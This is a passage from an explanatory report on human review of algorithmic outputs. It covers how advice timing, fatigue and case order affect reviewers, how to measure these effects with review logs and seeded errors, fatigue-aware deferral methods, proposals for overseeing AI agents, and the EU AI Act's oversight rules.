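Another option is to let reviewers request advice. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, with 80 participants, people asked for advice on 26.5% of pairs. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy when the advice was shown first. People tended to follow the advice they had asked for, probably because they were unsure. When the AI was wrong, they did better if they had not asked for advice, but by not asking they also missed correct advice that would have helped.

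In the next experiment, everyone saw the AI's answer and could request its similarity score for the faces. Those who did agreed with the AI less often. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people request an answer when they are undecided and a score when they already doubt the answer. The effect of on-demand information therefore depends partly on what the system offers.

#### Why neither order is always better

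When reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's advice, their final accuracy equals their initial accuracy, plus the share of cases where they correct a mistake after seeing the advice, minus the share where they abandon a right answer. Reviewers who almost never change their minds therefore gain little from even a very good AI, while those who often do gain only if they can tell good advice from bad.

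When reviewers see the AI's advice before making their own judgment, the effect of anchoring on their accuracy depends on how accurate the AI is. For X-ray findings on which radiologists usually agree, those who saw the advice first were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who made their own judgment first. When the AI was wrong, the advice-first group was right 62% of the time and the judgment-first group 66%. The AI was usually right, so the stronger anchoring in the advice-first group slightly improved overall accuracy. With a less accurate AI, the same anchoring could reduce it. The differences were small, and the experiment had too few radiologists to measure them precisely.

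The better choice also depends on the purpose of human review. If an institution wants the highest overall accuracy and its AI usually outperforms its staff, the larger problem may be staff ignoring correct advice. If it employs people mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, their accuracy on those mistakes matters more. On that measure, judgment-first did slightly better with the radiologists and worse in both experiments with members of the public.

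It is also uncertain whether people take longer when they make a judgment before seeing the advice. Radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image with either workflow, but individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. In the student records experiment, the task and questionnaire together took an average of 16.4 minutes with judgment first and 13.8 minutes with advice first.

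Even without a measured delay, the judgment-first radiologists gave the AI lower ratings for saving them time (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the advice-first group). They also found the advice useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% (p = .11). This gap was less than 10 percentage points over the first five images and as large as 30 points over the last five. Each radiologist saw the images in a different random order, so differences in image difficulty are unlikely to explain why the gap grew. People may come to see advice as useless if it always arrives after they have made up their minds.

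Zhang and Reicherts propose offering help while the reviewer is still thinking. In one of their studies, software helped pilots decide where to divert a flight by continuously highlighting possible problems at nearby airports. Pilots overrelied on this help less than on a direct recommendation, and took about as long to decide. The approach suits decisions that develop over several minutes better than a quick comparison of two faces.

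None of the three workflow comparisons tested whether the results change with workload or time on task. A provisional judgment is useful only if the reviewer makes it seriously. In the X-ray experiment, every finding was set to "absent" by default, so a hurried radiologist could have left the findings unchanged, revealed the AI's answer and worked from that.

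## Measuring and reducing the effects in a working review system

Most review software records who decided each case, when they decided it and what the algorithm had proposed. An organisation can search these records for effects of workload, case order and time of day. But the records seldom show which outputs were wrong, and an organisation can mistake a change in case mix for a change in how its staff review cases as easily as researchers can.

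### A regression on the review log

A suitable regression for a review log is

z(*p*) = α + β₁ × position + β₂ × hour + β₃ × load + β₄ × previous + γ × features

*p* is the chance that the reviewer overrides an output, and z is the function used to calculate d′. Position counts the cases since the reviewer's last break, and load counts the cases that arrived in the past hour. "Previous" is 1 if the reviewer overrode the last output and 0 otherwise. The features are the case details recorded in the log, such as type, source and the algorithm's score. Each reviewer has a separate constant, α (a fixed effect), which removes lasting differences in strictness between reviewers. The hour should enter as a set of categories, because a straight line would miss a midday dip and recovery.

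| Coefficient | What it may show | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Time on task | A sorted queue, or reviewers who stop early on bad days |
| Hour | Time of day | Different cases arriving at different hours, or a rush before closing |
| Load | Haste | Harder or more urgent cases at busy times |
| Previous decision | An order effect | Similar cases arriving together |

The regression can separate the effect of a case's position in the session from the effect of the time of day only if sessions start at different times. If everyone starts at nine and works at the same pace, the fortieth case always comes at about the same hour, and more data from that schedule will not separate the two effects.

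Workload should be measured by the number of cases that arrive, not the number completed. Reviewers who accept outputs without looking complete more cases, so counting completed cases would make carelessness look like a result of being busy. The regression should not control for the time spent on each case, because tiredness could affect decisions by making reviewers rush, and controlling for time would hide that part of the effect.

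Analysts sometimes give each session its own constant to allow for good and bad days, but this biases the coefficient on the previous decision downward. The constant fixes the session's average, so one override leaves fewer for the remaining cases, and independent decisions appear to alternate. In a linear version of the regression, the bias in a session of 40 cases is about −1/40, or −2.5 percentage points, which is close to the 3.3-point drop among asylum judges. With one constant per reviewer and thousands of cases each, the bias is negligible, but a slow drift in a reviewer's standards would then make successive decisions look too similar.

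None of these coefficients shows whether the reviewer has become less accurate. For that, the log needs some cases with known answers and the regression needs two more terms, one for whether the output was wrong and one for wrongness multiplied by position. The first measures d′ at the start of the session, and the second measures how d′ changes. For the earlier example, in which the catch rate fell from 80% in the morning to 65% in the afternoon, using "afternoon" in place of position gives:

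| Term | Only the criterion moved | Sensitivity fell |
|---|---|---|
| Output was wrong | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Afternoon | −0.46 | 0 |
| Wrong × afternoon | 0 | −0.46 |

The margins of error also have to allow for similarities among decisions by the same reviewer, because a log of 100,000 decisions by five reviewers is evidence about only five people.

### Random slots, repeated cases and seeded errors

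Having software assign cases to time slots at random gives better evidence, because the cases at four o'clock will then be like those at nine on average, including in ways the log doesn't record. Adjusting for a list of case features can't guarantee this. To separate the effect of the hour from that of time on task, the organisation would also have to vary when sessions start or when people take breaks.

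Differences between cases can be ruled out by showing a reviewer the same cases twice, some weeks apart, once early in a session and once late, with half of the cases appearing late first. If the reviewer overrides 30 of 200 cases only when they come early and 12 only when they come late, the override rate is nine percentage points lower late in the session. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split (p < .01). The method requires that the reviewer not recognise the repeated cases, and it shows only that decisions changed, not which ones were right.

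Seeded cases show which of a reviewer's decisions were right, because the organisation already knows the answers. Lane describes a review by Andrew Renshaw and Tarik Elsheikh that recommends two ways to do this with Pap slides. A laboratory can insert known abnormal slides into routine work, or screen the routine slides beforehand and use the abnormal ones it finds. Such controls were uncommon in cytology when Lane wrote in 2011.

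Seeded errors have to resemble the mistakes that matter, which is difficult because an organisation can only reuse errors that someone has already found. Errors that everyone missed were probably harder to spot, so the catch rate on seeded errors is likely to overstate the catch rate on real ones. This affects a comparison between morning and afternoon less if each seeded error appears in the morning for some reviewers and in the afternoon for others. The software must also remove the seeded errors before anyone acts on them.

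#### How many seeds it takes

Suppose an organisation wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% in the morning to 65% in the afternoon. It wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level if the fall is real. The number of wrong outputs it needs in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 136

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. A slightly different version of the formula gives 138, so the required sample is about 135 to 140 per period, or just over 270 in all.

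If naturally occurring errors affect 1% of outputs, collecting 136 errors in each of two periods would take about 13,600 outputs per period, or 27,200 in total. A reviewer who handles 100 outputs a day would need 272 working days to review that many, and a team of ten would need about 27. Someone would then have to recheck all 27,200, since the log does not show which errors reviewers accepted.

Seeding one wrong output per reviewer per day, alternating between morning and afternoon, would take a team of ten about 27 days. That is no faster than relying on errors in ordinary work, but the organisation would need to look up only 272 decisions.

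These figures assume that every decision is independent. If different reviewers work in each period, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of seeds per reviewer and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar results from the same reviewer are. With ten reviewers in each period and an ICC of 0.05, the requirement rises from 136 to about 222. If the same people work in both periods, their lasting differences cancel out, but the study must still allow for some reviewers declining more than others.

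Smaller declines are much harder to detect. To identify a fall from 80% to 75%, a team would need about 1,090 seeds per period. A small organisation that finds no significant difference after a month could therefore still have a decline of this size.

### The evidence for common remedies

**Caps on daily volume.** The best direct evidence for a cap is that the three technologists in the ThinPrep workload study did fewer full reviews, and perhaps missed more abnormal slides, when they worked faster. This supports limiting pace, which a daily cap does only indirectly, because a fast reviewer can use up the allowance by early afternoon. Lane reports that Renshaw and Elsheikh suggest setting limits for individual technologists from their results at different times of day and on different weekdays. This suits the large differences between people, but detecting even a 15-point fall between morning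 and afternoon would take roughly 270 seeds per technologist.

**Breaks and rotation.** Among English mammogram readers, breaks mainly raised the share of women recalled for further tests. This suggests that breaks restore a reviewer's willingness to flag a case more than their ability to tell which cases need flagging. Breaks would then help most where tired reviewers tend to accept everything. The two studies of telephone nurses had conflicting results on whether breaks matter. There is even less evidence for rotating reviewers, since time on task affected airport screeners only when the bags came quickly. Short turns are most likely to help reviewers who cannot set their own pace.

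**Randomised order.** In the CO-OPS trial, having two mammogram readers work in opposite orders did not increase the number of cancers they found. The trial did not compare random order with an order based on risk scores. Shuffling a queue ranked by risk would spread the targets evenly and make the log easier to analyse, but urgent cases would wait longer and reviewers would lose the information in the ranking. An organisation could keep most of the benefits of both shuffling and ranking by shuffling cases within bands of similar urgency.

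*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compares the five months before and the five months after a Baltimore hospital reduced its alerts. The hospital's software had warned prescribers about both "severe" and "intermediate" interactions between drugs. From January 2014 it warned only about severe ones.

| | Before | After |
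|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 241,915 | 245,757 |
| Orders that produced an alert | 61,923 (25.6%) | 39,254 (16.0%) |
| Orders withdrawn after an alert | 3,249 (5.3%) | 2,884 (7.4%) |
| Interaction alerts accepted | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Duplicate-drug alerts accepted | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy alerts accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |

The last three rows cover only orders with a single alert, where it is clear which warning the prescriber answered.

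The acceptance rate rose, but prescribers withdrew 365 fewer orders. The rate for interaction alerts could also have risen without any change in prescribers' attention. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced the same increase. The published counts do not separate severe from intermediate alerts before the change, so this explanation remains possible.

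The alerts that stayed the same are a better test of alert fatigue, and prescribers did not accept more of those. The fall for allergy alerts is hard to interpret because some of them used to appear alongside an intermediate interaction alert and so did not count as single alerts. Knight and colleagues note that earlier attempts to reduce alerts also had mixed results, and that two found no change in the share accepted.

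The hospital kept its most repetitive alerts, which warned prescribers whenever they reordered a drug the patient was already taking. These warnings made up 77% of single alerts after the change. The study therefore does not test whether removing repetition helps. The hospital interrupted about 22,700 fewer orders in five months, which may justify the change even if nobody became more attentive.

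**Seeded cases.** Seeds may improve detection as well as measure it, because they make errors more common. Adding one wrong output to every 100, when 1% are already wrong, doubles the odds of an error. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 who adjusts perfectly would lower the cut-off for flagging an output by ln(2) ÷ 2.12, or 0.33 standard deviations. The catch rate would rise from 80% to 88%, and false alarms would rise from 10% to 17%. Real reviewers may adjust less, and the benefit would probably fade once the seeding stopped. A seeded trial may therefore overstate how well reviewers detect errors without seeds.

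**Second readers.** A second reader tends to miss the same difficult cases as the first, especially if they can see the first decision. Cytologists estimate that rescreening Pap slides catches only about 30% of missed abnormalities. If the first reader misses 20% of errors, a second reader at that rate would leave 14%, compared with 4% if the second reader independently caught 80% of the missed errors. Second reading also doubles the number of reviews, so without extra staff it halves the time available for each.

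### Routing by estimated tiredness

In learning to defer, software decides some cases alone and sends others to a person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called FALCON that accounts for how many cases the person has already handled. Earlier methods assumed that the person is equally accurate all day.

FALCON keeps a counter, *n*, which rises by one each time the software sends a case to the person. The counter does not fall during a session and returns to zero before the next, so short breaks have no effect. The person's accuracy first rises during a warm-up:

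start + (peak − start) × (*n* ÷ *h*)²

After *h* cases, it declines along an S-shaped curve:

floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the midpoint of the decline and *k* is its steepness. One published example has a start of 90%, a peak of 100%, a floor of 70% and a *k* of 0.1. The peak comes 5% of the way through the session's workload and the midpoint at 37.5%. For a session of 200 cases, this gives:

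| Cases sent to the person | 0 | 10 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 98% | 85% | 72% | 70% |

Sending an easy case to the person therefore makes them less accurate on any harder case that follows. Over many simulated sessions, FALCON learns by trial and error when to send a case anyway. It gets a point for each correct decision, whether the person or the algorithm makes it, and a penalty if the share of cases it sends to the person falls outside a set range.

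Zhang and colleagues tested it on four sets of images, including colon tissue and everyday photographs. Their main measure is accuracy averaged over every possible division of work between the software and the person. FALCON beat the best competing method on all four sets, by between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points. On the everyday photographs, they also tried three patterns of fatigue without retraining the software for each:

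| Simulated fatigue | FALCON | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Normal | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Rapid | 71.7% | 67.5% |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated human performance in these tests. They generated the answers from the fatigue curve, with no human participants. The results therefore show that counting cases helps when accuracy depends on the count, but not that real reviewers' accuracy depends on it. To check the method against "real-world" behaviour, they took a curve from a 1997 paper by Helen Cowley and Alastair Gale, in which mammogram readers' correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They applied this curve to the colon images, again with simulated answers.

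Other evidence suggests a much smaller decline. In the English screening data, the estimated odds of detecting a cancer were about 8% lower after 200 cases, a difference that could have been due to chance. The simulated readers of colon tissue, by contrast, had peaks of 90% to 100% and lows of 60% to 70%.

At a given point in the session, the simulated person is also as likely to err on an obvious image as on a difficult one, and their errors are unrelated to the software's. Real people and algorithms often fail on the same cases, which would reduce the benefit of sending the software's difficult cases to a person.

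FALCON also divides decisions between the software and the person, rather than having the person review the software's output. When it estimates that the person is tired, the software makes the decision alone. In an organisation that relies on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes, this would leave cases late in the session unreviewed instead of poorly reviewed.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes estimating a person's cognitive load from their surroundings. Its example is a submarine technician who watches for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices while also operating the combat system. The software would infer a high load from signs such as more than 15 nearby contacts or three manoeuvres in the past hour, and show the technician fewer low-value alerts.

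Busy periods are also when an intrusion could do the most damage, so the design measures exposure to attack separately and shows more alerts when exposure is high. It also keeps hidden alerts for later audit and sends a sample to the technician regardless of load. Conklin and colleagues describe the central claim, that such signals predict worse human review, as a hypothesis.

### Proposals for overseeing AI agents

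AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, often asking a person to approve actions along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that frequent requests wear down the attention that approval requires. They propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and shifts that divide long-running oversight among several people. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and, when a reviewer misses one, triggering a break, a rotation or retraining.

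These proposals come from a position paper that does not test them. A rule that sends reviewers on a break after one missed error would also send many who were no more tired than usual, because a fresh reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors still misses one in five.

Mitchell and colleagues would also monitor whether reviews become shorter while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time. Either change could be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove fatigue. Mammogram readers sped up without a significant fall in the cancers they found, and disagreement should decline if the agent improves. Mitchell and colleagues cite the New York study of clinical reminders for the idea of tracking acceptance as people tire, but that study could not show changes within a day.

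Monitoring has drawbacks for reviewers too. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge staff performance, and that people may change how they work to improve their numbers. A reviewer who knows that fast approvals attract attention can leave each request open for another minute without reading it.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use, including some systems used in biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment. The provider, usually the developer, must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it.

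Article 14 does not mention workload, working hours, breaks or the order of cases. It allows a provider to specify oversight measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out. A provider could recommend a maximum pace or a schedule of breaks this way, but the article does not require it to. The closest provision to a staffing rule applies to remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

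The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". That support could include enough time to review each case, but the article does not define the phrase and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs record reviewers' decisions and times, they could supply the data for a regression.

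The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

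Enforcement will be difficult even then. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They also see a mismatch in responsibility, because the provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias arises in the workplace of the deployer, who controls the workload. Proving that a reviewer relied too heavily on an output requires knowing the right decision, which is often impossible. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise describes effective oversight as hard to assess with traditional compliance tests.

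Guidance may eventually fill some of the gap. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, lists "forced error" as an awareness measure in its non-binding guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025). When the agency revised the guide in December 2025, a European technical standard covering human oversight was still in development. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both deployers and providers accountable.

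The word "effective" needs a practical meaning, as a small exercise shows. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Faas and colleagues cite an account of effective oversight in which overseers must be in control of their own actions, and so not fatigued, but Article 14 does not include this condition.
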